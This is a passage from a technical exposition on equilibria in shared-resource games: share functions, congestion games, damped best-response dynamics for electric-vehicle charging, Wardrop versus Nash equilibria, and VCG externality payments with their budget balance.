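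Unlike a best response, which takes the others' total as given, this formula takes the whole load as given, including user i's own part. In equilibrium the amounts must add up to X. If everyone orders something, the sum is

X = Σθ / (1 + κ + Nκ).

The sum of the users' amounts falls as X rises, so it can equal X only once. The equilibrium is therefore unique, and setting the sum equal to X gives the solution. With θ = (6, 10) and κ = 1, X = 16/4 = 4, and the users order 1 and 3. The surplus is 23, compared with 25.33 at the optimum. User 1 receives more than its optimal 0.67 units because user 2 has cut its order to hold down the price.

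Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Joint Production Games and Share Functions*, call such a formula a replacement function. For a total of X, it gives the amount that, if removed, the user would put back as its best response to what is left. At a load of 5, for example, user 2's amount is 2.5, because its best response to the remaining 2.5 is to order 2.5.

Dividing this amount by X gives the user's share function. An equilibrium is a load at which the shares add up to 1. In the example, the shares are (6 − X)/2X and (10 − X)/2X. They add up to 1.29 at a load of 3.5 and to 0.6 at a load of 5. At a load of 4 they are 1/4 and 3/4, so 4 is an equilibrium.

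The shares also determine which users get nothing, so the planner never has to guess whom to leave out. If θ₁ were 2, user 1's share would reach zero at a load of 2 and stay at zero for higher loads. User 2's share alone would then have to equal 1, which happens at a load of 3.33. The formula for X without the maximum would instead give a load of 3 and an order of −0.5 for user 1.

Working with shares instead of amounts helps when a user's choice rises with the total. In the report game with a marginal-cost price, let S be the sum of all reports. While both users receive something, the equilibrium condition is

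rᵢ = (2/3)θᵢ + S/9.

Each user's report rises with the total S, so the argument that relies on falling amounts fails. However, each user's share, (2/3)θᵢ/S + 1/9, still falls as S rises. Because of this, when both θs are 10, the shares add up to 1 only at S = 17.14, or 8.57 per user, which matches the earlier answer.

Economists call a game aggregative if each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and the sum of all choices. Cornes and Hartley trace the one-equation method to Reinhard Selten's 1970 work on oligopoly. Szidarovszky and Yakowitz used it in 1977 to prove that Cournot competition has a unique equilibrium under certain assumptions, and in the mid-1980s Novshek relaxed the assumptions needed for existence. In the 1990s, Okuguchi applied the method to uniqueness, and Corchón used the same structure slightly differently. Most of this work required each player's choice to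 fall as the total rises, but share functions remove that requirement.

Cornes and Hartley's main example is a fishing ground open to everyone, where each person's share of the catch equals their share of the total labour. They prove that the equilibrium is unique and that newcomers never make the existing fishers better off, even if preferences differ. The quantity game behaves the same way. If a third user with θ = 8 joins the users with 6 and 10, the load rises from 4 to 4.8, and the original users' orders fall from 1 and 3 to 0.6 and 2.6. Their gains fall from 1.5 and 13.5 to 0.54 and 10.14.

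### When each user knows only its own valuation

With private valuations, each user has a reporting rule r(θ) instead of a single report, and a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a fixed point among these rules. If θ can take only a few values, each rule is a short list of numbers, and Rosen's theorem still applies when its conditions hold. If θ can take any value in a range, each rule is a curve, and proving existence requires more advanced theorems. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) proves one that doesn't require players to share the same prior beliefs. It constructs a substitute game in which they do share them, then applies an earlier existence theorem to that game.

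The report game with a marginal-cost price is much easier if everyone always receives something, as in the earlier case where θ is 8 or 12 with equal probability. If the other user's report averages m, the best response is

r(θ) = 0.75θ + m/8.

Averaging both sides over the two valuations gives m = 7.5 + m/8, so m = 8.57 and

r(θ) = 0.75θ + 1.07.

This rule gives the earlier reports of 7.07 and 10.07. Finding the rule now requires solving one equation in m, just as finding the N orders required solving one equation in X. The equation in m has only one solution because m is multiplied by only 1/8 on the right side.

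That weak coupling also limits the effect of wrong beliefs. If both users thought that θ averaged 11 instead of 10, the constant in the rule would rise only from 1.07 to 1.18. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives a more general bound on how far equilibrium strategies move when beliefs change slightly.

Linear rules are also common in models of competing sellers. *Empirical Framework for Cournot Oligopoly with Private Information* (2021) proves, under its assumptions, that there is a unique Bayesian equilibrium in which each firm's output falls linearly with its private cost. In the report game, linearity depends on every user receiving some of the resource. This holds when θ is 8 or 12, because even a low-value user who meets a high-value one gets 1.36 units.

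The linear rule fails if θ is 2 or 18 with equal probability. The mean is still 10, so the rule would prescribe reports of 2.57 and 14.57. When one user has the low valuation and the other has the high one, the allocation formula gives the low-value user −3.14 units. The planner instead gives that user nothing and serves only the high-value user.

This changes both reports. A low-value user receives something only if the other user also has θ = 2, so it reports 1.71, as if it knew this to be the case. A high-value user who meets a low-value one has no rival to give up units when the price rises, so its price impact is 1 instead of 1/2. Its best report r balances the two cases:

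½[(2/3)(18 − r) − (2r − h)/9] + ½[(18 − r)/2 − r/4] = 0,

where h is the report of a high-value rival. In equilibrium r = h, which gives 13.75. The mean report is no longer enough to find the best response, because the user also has to know how often it, or its rival, will be left out.

Two points always lie on some line, so the bend shows only with more valuations. Suppose a user could, very rarely, have another θ, while the rival still reports 1.71 or 13.75 with equal probability. Its best reports would be:

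| θ | Best report | Receives something from the planner when the rival reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.71 only |
| 8 | 5.33 | 1.71 only |
| 9 | 6.00 | 1.71 only |
| 10 | 8.05 | 1.71 or 13.75 |
| 18 | 13.75 | 1.71 or 13.75 |

The report rises by 0.67 as θ goes from 8 to 9, and by 2.05 as θ goes from 9 to 10. It jumps from 6.07 to 7.41 at θ ≈ 9.1, because above that value the user does better by reporting enough to get some units even against a high-value rival. When θ is near 9.1, the payoff has two peaks as a function of the report, so Rosen's concavity condition fails.

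The quantity game has no such jump, because the planner fills every order. If the other user's order averages m, a user's best order is max(0, (θ − m)/3). With θ equal to 2 or 18, low-value users order nothing and high-value users order 5.14. The best order has a kink where it reaches zero, but it is continuous in m, and the payoff stays concave.

### Several resources

A user who can spread its demand over several servers, roads or links faces a separate load on each, so one equation is no longer enough. The usual model is an atomic splittable congestion game, in which each user is large enough to affect the loads ("atomic") and can divide its demand ("splittable").

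Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, analyse a game in which users send jobs to servers of different speeds. A server that can process μ jobs per unit of time and receives λ has an average response time of 1/(μ − λ), and each user minimises the average response time of its own jobs. They prove that each user has exactly one best response to any feasible choices by the others. They then state the equilibrium conditions separately, because these must hold for all users at once.

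In one of their examples, two users each send 4 jobs per unit of time to a fast server with μ = 8.5 and a slow one with μ = 0.6. If user 2 sends everything to the fast server, user 1 should send 0.31 to the slow one by Kishor and Niyogi's formula. This solves user 1's problem exactly, but it is not an equilibrium, because user 2 would then gain by moving 0.08 to the slow server. In the symmetric equilibrium, each user sends 0.17 to the slow server.

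An equilibrium can be optimal for each user without being good for the group. In this equilibrium the fast server carries slightly too much load, and the total cost is 0.3% above the minimum. But Kishor and Niyogi construct systems with one fast server and many slow ones in which the ratio of equilibrium cost to minimum cost grows without limit as servers and users are added. They propose penalties that give more weight to delays on faster servers. With identical users, these penalties shift load towards slower servers, but they caution that the shift alone does not guarantee a lower total cost.

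Their uniqueness theorem covers only symmetric equilibria among identical users. For congestion games in general, Harks finds exactly which prices rule out multiple equilibria, whatever routes or limits the users have. If f(x) is the price per unit at load x, the main condition with N users is

x·f″(x) ≤ [2(N + 1)/(N − 1)]·f′(x).

In addition, f(x) + x·f′(x) must be strictly increasing. The main condition limits how sharply the price can curve upwards. A price proportional to a power of the load satisfies it for powers up to seven with two users and up to five with three. Powers up to three satisfy it with any number of users, so the linear marginal cost in the standard example always does. If a price function does not satisfy it, some game built from scaled and shifted copies of that function has more than one equilibrium. A planner can therefore check the prices without knowing which routes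 are open to each user.

With a single resource and an increasing, convex price, each user's amount falls as the load X rises, so the equation for X has one solution. This holds even when Rosen's inequality with equal weights fails, which Harks shows can happen with a single resource.

The structure of users' options can also guarantee uniqueness. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) considers users who each divide a fixed demand among resources, with limits on how much they can place on any group of them. The limits must have diminishing returns, meaning that adding a resource to a larger group raises the limit by no more than adding it to a smaller one. The equilibrium is then unique for any smooth, strictly increasing and convex prices, even if different users face different prices for the same resource.

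Parallel links or servers are the simplest case, and Orda, Rom and Shimkin proved uniqueness for them under convexity assumptions, so Kishor and Niyogi's model probably has no asymmetric equilibria. Networks are harder because a route may need several links in sequence. Bhaskar, Fleischer, Hoy and Huang found a network with several equilibria even though all users face the same prices.

Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when one is guaranteed to exist. In *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (2018), Klimm and Warode show that computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in networks where prices are linear in the load but differ between users. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general finite game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Finding an equilibrium that also meets a requirement, such as a limit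 on cost, can be harder still. Bhaskar and Lolakapuri proved that this is NP-hard for some nonlinear prices.

Klimm and Warode's result depends on having both a network and prices that differ between users. If all users face the same linear prices, the equilibrium minimises a single convex function, and standard methods can approximate it efficiently. If prices differ but users' options have the diminishing-returns structure, Harks's algorithm computes the exact equilibrium in polynomial time.

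## Computing the equilibrium when there are many users

With a single resource, a planner who knows every user's θ can find the equilibrium of the quantity game by solving one equation. Usually the planner doesn't know these values, so the users have to reach the equilibrium themselves by adjusting their orders. In each round of the obvious procedure, the planner announces the latest orders and each user replies with its best response. The orders may never settle, even when the equilibrium is unique.

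### When everyone responds at once

In the quantity game with κ = 1 and θ = 10 for everybody, a user's best order is (10 − Q)/3, where Q is the total of the others' orders. If all N users currently order x, each of them next orders

(10 − (N − 1)x)/3.

If everyone orders one more unit, everyone's next order therefore changes by −(N − 1)/3, which is the slope of the combined response. With two users the slope is −1/3, so each round reduces the error to a third of its size and reverses its sign. With three users the slope is −2/3, and the orders still converge, but more slowly.

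With four users the slope is −1, so the error never shrinks. The equilibrium order is 1.67 units, but if all four users start by ordering 1 unit, each orders 2.33 in the next round, then 1 again, and they keep alternating. With five users the error grows by a third each round, until everyone alternates between ordering 0 and 3.33 units.

Each user responds sensibly to the previous round, but all the users make the same correction at once. Errors that cancel out are harmless. For example, if one user orders one unit too many and another orders one too few, the total is right and both errors shrink by two thirds in one round.

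For other values of κ the slope is −κ(N − 1)/(1 + 2κ), and the orders converge if κ(N − 3) < 1. With up to three users, the orders therefore converge however steeply the marginal cost rises. With more users, they converge only if the marginal cost is flat enough.

Theocharis published the classic result of this kind in 1960, for Cournot competition between sellers with linear demand and constant marginal cost. There the slope is −(N − 1)/2, so simultaneous adjustment converges with two sellers, cycles with three and diverges with four or more. In the quantity game with κ = 1, the cycle appears at four users instead of three because a user values each further unit less and so reacts less to the price.

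A larger population usually comes with more capacity, which flattens the marginal cost. Let κ = 2/N, so that the marginal cost is 2m, where m is the average load per user. Suppose also that users take the price as given. Each then orders 10 − 2m units, or nothing if that is negative, and the average load follows

m ← 10 − 2m.

The equilibrium is 3.33. Starting from 3, the average goes to 4, 2 and 6, and then swings between 0 and 10. With more than six users, the iteration fails to converge even if users allow for their effect on the price instead of taking it as given. The slope of their best response is then −2(N − 1)/(N + 4), which reaches −1 at six users and approaches −2 as N grows.

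### Taking smaller steps

The planner can stop the swings by damping the announcements. Instead of announcing the load that users have just ordered, it moves its previous announcement only a fraction λ of the way towards that load:

m ← (1 − λ)m + λ(10 − 2m) = 10λ + (1 − 3λ)m.

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − 3λ, so the announcements converge if λ is below 2/3. With λ = 1/2, they go from 3 to 3.5, 3.25 and 3.375. With λ = 1/3, they reach the equilibrium of 3.33 in one round. Convergence is slow when λ is very small, with each round removing only 3% of the error at λ = 0.01. More generally, if the combined response has slope −s, λ must be below 2/(1 + s), and convergence is fastest at λ = 1/(1 + s).

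A planner who doesn't know the slope can use shrinking steps, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The steps eventually become small enough for any slope, but their sum grows without limit, so the announcements can still move as far as necessary. Starting from 3, this rule gives 4, 3 and 3.33.

Tembine, Tempone and Vilanova (2012), in *Mean-field learning*, trace this kind of averaging to Mann (1953) and Krasnoselskij (1955). Their example is the rule a ← 1/a, which, starting from 4, alternates forever between 4 and 1/4. Averaging each value with its reciprocal instead gives 4, 2.13, 1.30 and 1.03, approaching the fixed point at 1.

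Tembine and colleagues give an example of a resource-sharing game with the same difficulty. Each player chooses a demand, pays a fixed price per unit of it, and receives a share of the capacity roughly in proportion to it. Tembine and colleagues note that the best response is not a contraction, meaning that it does not always bring two starting points closer together. If the small constant in their sharing formula is negligible, the slope of the best response at the equilibrium is 1 − N/2 with N players, which reaches −1 when N is four.

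The report game with a marginal-cost price hardly needs damping. With κ = 1, the slope of its combined response is (N − 1)/(N(N + 2)), which is never above 0.14 and falls to about 0.01 with 100 users. If four users start by reporting 10, their next two reports are 9.58 and 9.53, close to the equilibrium of 9.52. Because each report is a schedule, when everyone asks for more, the planner reduces all the allocations in the same round, whereas in the quantity game that correction comes a round later.

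### Charging a fleet of electric vehicles

An electric car is usually plugged in for longer than it needs to charge, so its owner has some choice about when. If most owners start charging when they get home in the evening, they create a new peak in demand. In *Decentralized Charging Control of Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles*, Ma, Callaway and Hiskens study how vehicles could spread their charging over the night without a central operator setting each one's schedule.

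In their model, each vehicle must take a fixed amount of energy overnight. It chooses how much to take in each hour to minimize its bill, treating the average charging schedule as fixed. The price in an hour rises with the ratio of total demand to generating capacity. Capacity and other customers' demand grow in proportion to the number of vehicles, so the price depends on the vehicles' average load, much as marginal cost does when κ = 2/N.

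The cheapest plan for the whole system is "valley-filling". Vehicles charge when other demand is low, and total demand is the same in every hour in which they charge. If total demand differed between two of those hours, moving some charging from the busier hour to the quieter one would reduce the cost of generation.

The utility and the vehicles search for this plan before the night begins. The utility broadcasts a forecast of other customers' demand and an average charging schedule, each vehicle proposes its own best schedule, and the utility broadcasts the new average. They repeat this until the proposals stop changing. Since the vehicles compute their proposals in parallel, a larger fleet does not take longer.

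Without modification, the procedure oscillates, as a two-hour example shows. Suppose that each vehicle needs 1 unit, that other customers use 3 units per vehicle in hour 1 and 2.6 in hour 2, and that the price in each hour equals the total load per vehicle. Valley-filling puts 0.3 units in hour 1 and 0.7 in hour 2, for a load of 3.3 in both. If the utility first announces an even split, the prices are 3.5 and 3.1, so every vehicle moves all its charging to hour 2. The prices become 3 and 3.6, so every vehicle moves to hour 1, and the vehicles keep alternating between the two hours. In the quantity game, falling marginal value limits how far a user reacts to a price. Here the value of charging depends only on the total energy a vehicle receives, so even the smallest price difference moves all of its charging to the cheaper hour.

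Ma and colleagues therefore damp each vehicle's response by adding a penalty to its cost, equal to δ times the squared difference between its charging and the average, summed over the hours. In the two-hour case, with prices p₁ and p₂, a vehicle departs from the announced average by (p₁ − p₂)/(4δ). With δ = 1/2, the vehicles move from the even split to valley-filling in one round. With δ = 1/4, they overshoot, and their charging in hour 1 alternates between 0.5 and 0.1 units indefinitely.

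Ma and colleagues prove convergence to a unique equilibrium if δ is at least half the steepest slope of the price and less than its shallowest slope, both measured with respect to the average charging rate. Such a δ exists only if the price curve's steepest slope is less than twice its shallowest over the range of demand that charging can produce. They concede that this condition is hard to satisfy near capacity, where supply curves are usually very steep, but expect the difficulty to matter less overnight.

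They test the method on summer demand in the region of the Midwest ISO, a US grid operator, with electric vehicles making up about 30% of the region's vehicles. All the electric vehicles start 15% charged and can charge from 8 pm to 8 am. When every one has a 10 kWh battery, the procedure fills the valley within a few rounds. It reaches the same result when δ is slightly too small to meet the theorem's condition, but fails to converge when δ is much smaller. The condition is also stricter than necessary in the two-hour example, where it requires a δ of at least 1/2 but any δ above 1/4 is enough.

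If all vehicles are identical, the penalty is zero at the equilibrium because everyone charges at the average rate. If they differ, some must deviate from the average, and the penalty can distort their schedules. Ma and colleagues simulate a fleet in which half the vehicles need 10 kWh, 30% need 15 kWh and 20% need 20 kWh. Total demand is flat between 10 pm and 8 am, when all three groups are charging. Their theory guarantees a flat total only in such hours, because a vehicle that has stopped charging can't charge any less.

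The distortion can be small. In the two-hour example with δ = 1/2, suppose half the vehicles need 0.2 units and half need 1.8. Those with the smaller need charge only in hour 2. The others charge 0.7 units in hour 1 and 1.1 in hour 2, so the total loads per vehicle are 3.35 and 3.25 instead of 3.3 in both hours. If the price equals the marginal cost, generation costs about 0.02% more than the minimum.

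A larger concern is that owners could save money by ignoring the penalty if it exists only in their vehicles' software. For example, a vehicle with the greater need charges 0.7 units in hour 1 although hour 2 is cheaper by 0.1 per unit. The result is an equilibrium of the game with the penalty, so the utility would have to collect the penalty as a real charge or require vehicles to follow the procedure.

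### Damping by the coordinator

The penalty can be much smaller if the coordinator damps its announcements. *Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control* (Grammatico, Parise and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways to update the broadcast in a charging model with a linear price. If the coordinator announces the latest average, convergence requires δ above a quarter of the price's slope, as in the two-hour example. If it moves the broadcast a fixed fraction of the way toward the latest average, any fraction works when δ is at or above that value. If the steps shrink over time, the process converges for every positive δ.

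In the paper's simulation with δ = 0.0001, plain announcements oscillate indefinitely, while shrinking steps lead to valley-filling. A smaller penalty δ also causes less distortion when vehicles differ. Lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.01 in the two-hour example reduces the difference between the hourly loads from 0.1 to 0.004. However, shrinking steps converge more slowly. When plain announcements converge, the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round, whereas with shrinking steps that percentage declines.

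These conditions do not depend on each vehicle's own limits, such as when it is plugged in or how fast it can charge, so the coordinator can choose its steps without knowing those limits. With quadratic costs, a vehicle's best feasible schedule is the one closest, under a suitable measure of distance, to the schedule it would choose without limits. If the feasible schedules form a convex set, moving two schedules to their closest feasible ones never pushes them further apart.

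Later work relaxes the other assumptions. *Exponentially convergent decentralized charging control for large populations of plug-in electric vehicles* (Grammatico, 2016) lets quadratic costs differ between vehicles and designs a controller whose error shrinks exponentially. *Dynamic Control of Agents playing Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints* (Grammatico, 2016) allows more general convex costs and shared limits, such as a cap on the total load. In its method, a coordinator updates an estimate of the average and a charge that keeps users within the shared limit. The method converges whenever the costs are strongly convex and the constraints are convex.

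### How far price takers are from a Nash equilibrium

In these schemes, each user responds to a broadcast average as if its own choice did not affect that average. The result is a Wardrop equilibrium, named after John Wardrop for his 1952 work on road traffic, in which no user can gain by changing its choice while the average stays fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, users allow for their own effect on the average. A user could do this here too if it knew the number of users, because it could then subtract its own choice from the announced average, as Tembine and colleagues point out.

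In the quantity game with κ = 2/N, each user orders 3.33 units at the Wardrop equilibrium, which is also the optimum because the price equals marginal cost. At the Nash equilibrium, each user orders 10/(3 + 2/N) units, which quickly approaches 3.33 as N grows.

| Users | Order at the Nash equilibrium | Surplus lost relative to the optimum | Gain to one user who abandons the Wardrop equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
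| 2 | 2.50 | 6.25% | 1.85 |
| 10 | 3.13 | 0.39% | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3.31 | 0.004% | 0.002 |

For comparison with the last column, the payoff at the Wardrop equilibrium is 5.56. With 100 users, a user who works out their own effect on the price gains about 0.04%.

*Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues, 2017) gives a general bound on how much a user can gain by deviating from a Wardrop equilibrium. Let R be the largest size of any user's choice and L the fastest rate at which a user's cost can change with the average choice. With N users, no user can gain more than 2RL/N, because one user can move the average by at most 2R/N.

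The two equilibria could still be far apart, because users might be almost indifferent between very different choices. To rule out this near-indifference, Paccagnan and colleagues assume strong monotonicity, a version of Rosen's uniqueness condition with a minimum strength α. If users share no constraints, the distance between the two lists of choices (the square root of the sum of squared differences) is then at most L/(α√N). With shared constraints, the bound applies to equilibria that split the burden of those constraints equally.

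In the quantity game, each user's order differs by about 2.2/N between the two equilibria, so the distance between the equilibria over all N users is about 2.2/√N. The bound also shrinks as 1/√N, but it is conservative. If orders can range from 0 to 10, then L = 20 and α = 1, and the bound is 20/√N. The bound on the gain from deviating is even looser: for 100 users it is 4, while the actual gain is 0.002.

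Paccagnan and colleagues find a similar pattern when they simulate electric vehicles with different energy needs, charging times and power limits. The distance between the average schedules at the two equilibria shrinks at about the same rate as the bound, but is much smaller than the bound. An earlier bound of this kind covered only routing and congestion games whose populations grow by adding identical copies of existing users, while the newer one allows the added users to differ. Paccagnan (2018) obtained the newer bound in *Distributed control and game design* while looking for conditions under which all Nash equilibria are efficient.

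### A function that every update raises

Users can also reach the Nash equilibrium itself, without damping, if they take turns. In the quantity game, user i's marginal payoff, θᵢ − xᵢ − κX − κxᵢ, is also the rate at which the following function of all the orders rises when user i orders more:

P = surplus − (κ/2)Σxᵢ².

If one user changes its order and the others do not, P changes by the same amount as that user's payoff. A game with such a function is a potential game, and P is its potential. P is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum, where no user can gain by changing its order. The equilibrium is therefore the allocation that maximises the surplus minus (κ/2)Σxᵢ². In the standard example, P is 22.22 at the optimum and 25 at the equilibrium, where each user orders 2.5 units.

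If users take turns, each best response raises P unless that user already has its best order, so the orders converge for any number of users. Suppose κ = 1 and four users start from zero. Taking turns, they order 3.33, 2.22, 1.48 and 0.99 in the first round and 1.77, 1.92, 1.77 and 1.51 in the second, approaching 1.67 each. If they all respond at once, every order alternates between 0 and 3.33. P is zero at both points and reaches its maximum of 33.33 between them, where each user orders 1.67.

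Taking turns is slow when there are many users, because 1,000 users need 1,000 separate updates per round. Users can instead all update at once with a step of size λ = 1/N, which also raises P. The resulting list is the average of N lists, each with a different user moved to its best response. None of those lists has a lower P than the current one, and since P is concave, neither does their average. This guarantee doesn't require knowing the slope, but the step is often far smaller than necessary. With 100 users and κ = 2/N, the step is 0.01, although steps above 0.6 would still converge.

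Ma and colleagues place their charging game in the class of potential games, which Monderer and Shapley identified in 1996. In the quantity game, however, the potential depends on marginal cost being linear. If marginal cost is nonlinear, one user's order affects a second user's marginal payoff by an amount that depends on how much that second user buys, and in general no single function can match everyone's payoffs. Price takers don't have this problem because, at a price of C′(X), their marginal payoff is vᵢ′(xᵢ) − C′(X), which is the rate at which the surplus rises. Paccagnan and colleagues likewise find that a potential exists for the Wardrop versions of their charging and traffic games, but not for the Nash versions.

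### Users who value several destinations differently

Potential functions also help when users choose between congested resources that they value differently. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) models a continuous population in which each user is too small to affect congestion. Each user has a separate value for each outcome, such as a destination or a charging station, and chooses a way to reach one. Applications include air taxis that share routes and landing sites.

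Listing every user's choice would take infinitely many numbers, but Su and colleagues prove that a few are enough to describe any equilibrium. These are the total traffic on each route and, for each group of users, the lowest congestion cost of reaching each outcome. When utility is value minus congestion cost, each user picks the outcome where this difference is largest. With hard capacity limits, an equilibrium may not exist.

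In their example, users of total mass 9 choose between two destinations, and their values for each are spread evenly between 0 and 3. Reaching destination 1 costs 33 + 6f₁ when a mass f₁ goes there, and reaching destination 2 costs 4f₂. At equilibrium, the costs are 36 and 34, so users go to destination 1 only if they value it at least 2 more than destination 2. These users have a mass of 0.5, and the other 8.5 go to destination 2.

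The whole equilibrium depends on one number, the cost difference t, but simple updating would not find it. If users respond to an announced difference t between 0 and 3, the mass going to destination 1 is (3 − t)²/2, and the new difference is

t ← 5(3 − t)² − 3.

This rule has a slope of −10 at t = 2. Starting from 1.9, the difference goes to 3.05 and then −3, after which the entire population alternates between the two destinations. With a step of 0.1, the difference goes from 1.9 to 2.01 and then 2.00.

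For utilities of this form, Su and colleagues show that an equilibrium maximises a concave function of the traffic, so a planner can look for it with methods from convex optimisation. The function is the highest total value that users can get if a given mass must go to each destination, minus the Beckmann potential, which is the sum over resources of the area under the congestion-cost curve up to the current traffic. Finding the assignment that achieves the highest total value is a problem in optimal transport, the study of the best way to match one distribution to another. Su and colleagues leave convergence guarantees for particular algorithms to future work.

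To find the social optimum, the planner replaces the Beckmann potential with the total congestion cost. In the example, this moves the dividing line from 2 to 1, so a mass of 2 goes to destination 1 and 7 to destination 2. The total congestion cost falls from 307 to 286, and the total value users get from their destinations rises from 14.7 to 16.8. Tolls can produce this outcome if each user pays for the delay they add to everyone else's trip, which is 12 at destination 1 and 28 at destination 2.

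## Charging each user the cost it imposes on others

A toll equal to the delay that one more traveller causes works well when each traveller is too small to change the toll. In the standard example, however, each user is large enough to move the price, so it understates its valuation. The planner can remove this incentive by charging each user the whole loss that its presence causes everyone else. Economists call this charge an externality payment or a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

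### Why truthful reporting is best

The planner collects the reports and chooses the allocation that maximises the reported surplus. It then solves the problem again without user i. Let W₋ᵢ be the highest surplus the others could have if user i were absent. User i pays

tᵢ = W₋ᵢ − [Σvⱼ(xⱼ) − C(X)], with the sum over all users j other than i.

The bracket is the value of the others' units when user i is present, minus the total cost, including the cost of user i's units. The payment therefore covers both the extra cost and the value of the units the others give up.

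In the standard example, one user alone would receive 5 units, for a surplus of 25. With both users present, the other user's 3.33 units are worth 27.78 and the total load costs 22.22, which leaves 5.56. Each user pays the difference, 25 − 5.56 = 19.44, and gains 8.33.

To see why nobody gains by lying, subtract the payment from user i's value. Its payoff is

vᵢ(xᵢ) + Σvⱼ(xⱼ) − C(X) − W₋ᵢ.

The first three terms are the total surplus, calculated from user i's true valuation and the others' reports. If user i reports truthfully, the planner chooses the allocation that maximises this sum, so a false report cannot increase it. The last term does not depend on user i's report. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, gives essentially this proof and credits the result to Groves and Loeb.

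The table shows user 1's outcomes when its θ is 10.

| User 2's report | Units for a truthful user 1 | Payment | Payoff from reporting 9 | Payoff from reporting 10 | Payoff from reporting 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 11.67 | 12.00 | 10.67 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 19.44 | 8.00 | 8.33 | 7.00 |
| 13 | 2.33 | 16.53 | 3.75 | 4.08 | 2.75 |

User 2's report changes user 1's units, payment and payoff, but it no longer changes user 1's best report, which is 10 in every row.

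Both the users and the planner do better than in the equilibrium under a marginal-cost price. Each user's gain rises from 8.16 to 8.33, and the planner's revenue minus cost rises from 16.33 to 16.67.

### A separate price for each unit

The payment is also an area under a price curve. Let Pᵢ(z) be the marginal cost when user i takes z units and the planner divides the rest optimally among the others. In the standard example, the other user then takes (10 − z)/2 units, so the marginal cost is (10 + z)/2. It starts at 5 for user i's first sliver and reaches 6.67 for its last. The area under the curve is

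∫ (10 + z)/2 dz from 0 to 3.33 = 19.44,

the same payment as before. The two calculations agree because each further sliver for user i reduces the others' surplus at the rate Pᵢ(z). Adding up these reductions from zero to xᵢ gives the others' whole loss.

Under a marginal-cost price, the user would pay 6.67 for each of the 3.33 units, or 22.22 in total. Under the externality payment, buying one more unit does not raise the price of the earlier ones, so the user wants every unit worth more than Pᵢ(z). With N identical users and κ = 1, the two bills differ by x²/(2N), so when N is large, users gain little by misreporting under a marginal-cost price, even without externality payments.

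Since user i's report doesn't affect the curve, the planner could show user i the curve as a price list and let it choose an amount. Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026) describe such a menu in *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*, for a retailer and a supplier who privately know their own costs. In their example, the retailer's preferred delivery plan costs the retailer $220 and the supplier $610. The plan with the lowest total cost costs the retailer $250 and the supplier $460. To switch to it, the supplier makes an externality payment of $30, the increase in the retailer's cost.

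The retailer can add a fixed activity fee. With a fee of $50, it offers four alternative plans at prices from $60 to $90, and the supplier does best by choosing the joint optimum at $80. The fee is the same for every plan, so it does not affect which one the supplier prefers. But a fee above $120 would exceed the total gain from coordinating, and the supplier would refuse to take part.

### Whether the payments cover the cost

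If the cost is convex and C(0) = 0, the planner never runs a deficit. The proof compares each payment with the user's incremental cost, C(X) − C(X − xᵢ), which is what the planner would save by not providing that user's units.

If user i were absent, the planner could leave everyone else's allocation as it is. The best allocation without user i must be at least as good, so

W₋ᵢ ≥ Σvⱼ(xⱼ) − C(X − xᵢ).

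Substituting this into the payment formula gives tᵢ ≥ C(X) − C(X − xᵢ). Each user therefore pays at least its incremental cost.

It remains to show that the incremental costs add up to at least C(X). The load X − xᵢ lies between 0 and X. A convex curve through the origin lies on or below the straight line from the origin to C(X), so

C(X − xᵢ) ≤ (1 − xᵢ/X)·C(X).

Each incremental cost is then at least (xᵢ/X)·C(X). The fractions xᵢ/X add up to 1, so the incremental costs add up to at least C(X), which completes the proof. In the standard example, each incremental cost is 16.67 and each payment is 19.44, so the planner collects 38.89 and spends 22.22.

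A fixed cost violates the assumption that C(0) = 0. If the planner had to spend 20 whether or not it served anyone, the payments would not change, since no user causes that cost. The total cost would be 42.22, 3.33 more than revenue, although serving the users would still produce a positive surplus.

A different assumption fails in the electricity case studied in *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (Eriksen and Kazempour, 2026), where 19 Danish consumers share the output of a solar plant. An intermediary forecasts how much each will need from the grid and trades that amount a day ahead. When the forecasts are wrong, the group pays a penalty if its shortage or excess adds to the imbalance of the whole power system. One consumer's shortage can cancel another's excess, and in 2024 this reduced the total penalty by 10%, to €179,981.

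Charging each consumer its incremental cost would have left the intermediary €10,995 short. For consumers whose use is fixed, incremental cost is the same as the externality payment defined above. Eriksen and Kazempour's version of VCG calculates the loss to the others from the penalty rate that the whole group faces. Under this version, no consumer ever pays and some receive money, so the deficit is €190,976, more than the entire cost.

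The proof fails here because individual errors can be positive or negative. The penalty still satisfies the assumptions that it is convex in the group's net error and zero when that error is zero. Suppose one consumer is 3 units short, another has 2 units too many, and each unit of net shortage costs €1. The group pays €1. Without the first consumer it would pay nothing, and without the second it would pay €3. The incremental costs are therefore €1 and −€2, which add up to −€1. The load without the first consumer is −2, which is not between 0 and X.

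In the Danish data, the incremental costs added up to exactly the penalty in the 77% of hours when no single consumer's departure would have reversed the direction of the group's error. The whole shortfall came from the other 23% of hours.

Bergemann and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. The payments leave a deficit when the participants are complements, each making the others better off. In the paper's supply-chain example, an outside organiser would collect $30 from the supplier and pay the retailer $150. The payments leave a surplus when the participants compete, as users who share a convex cost do.

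### Whether other payments would work

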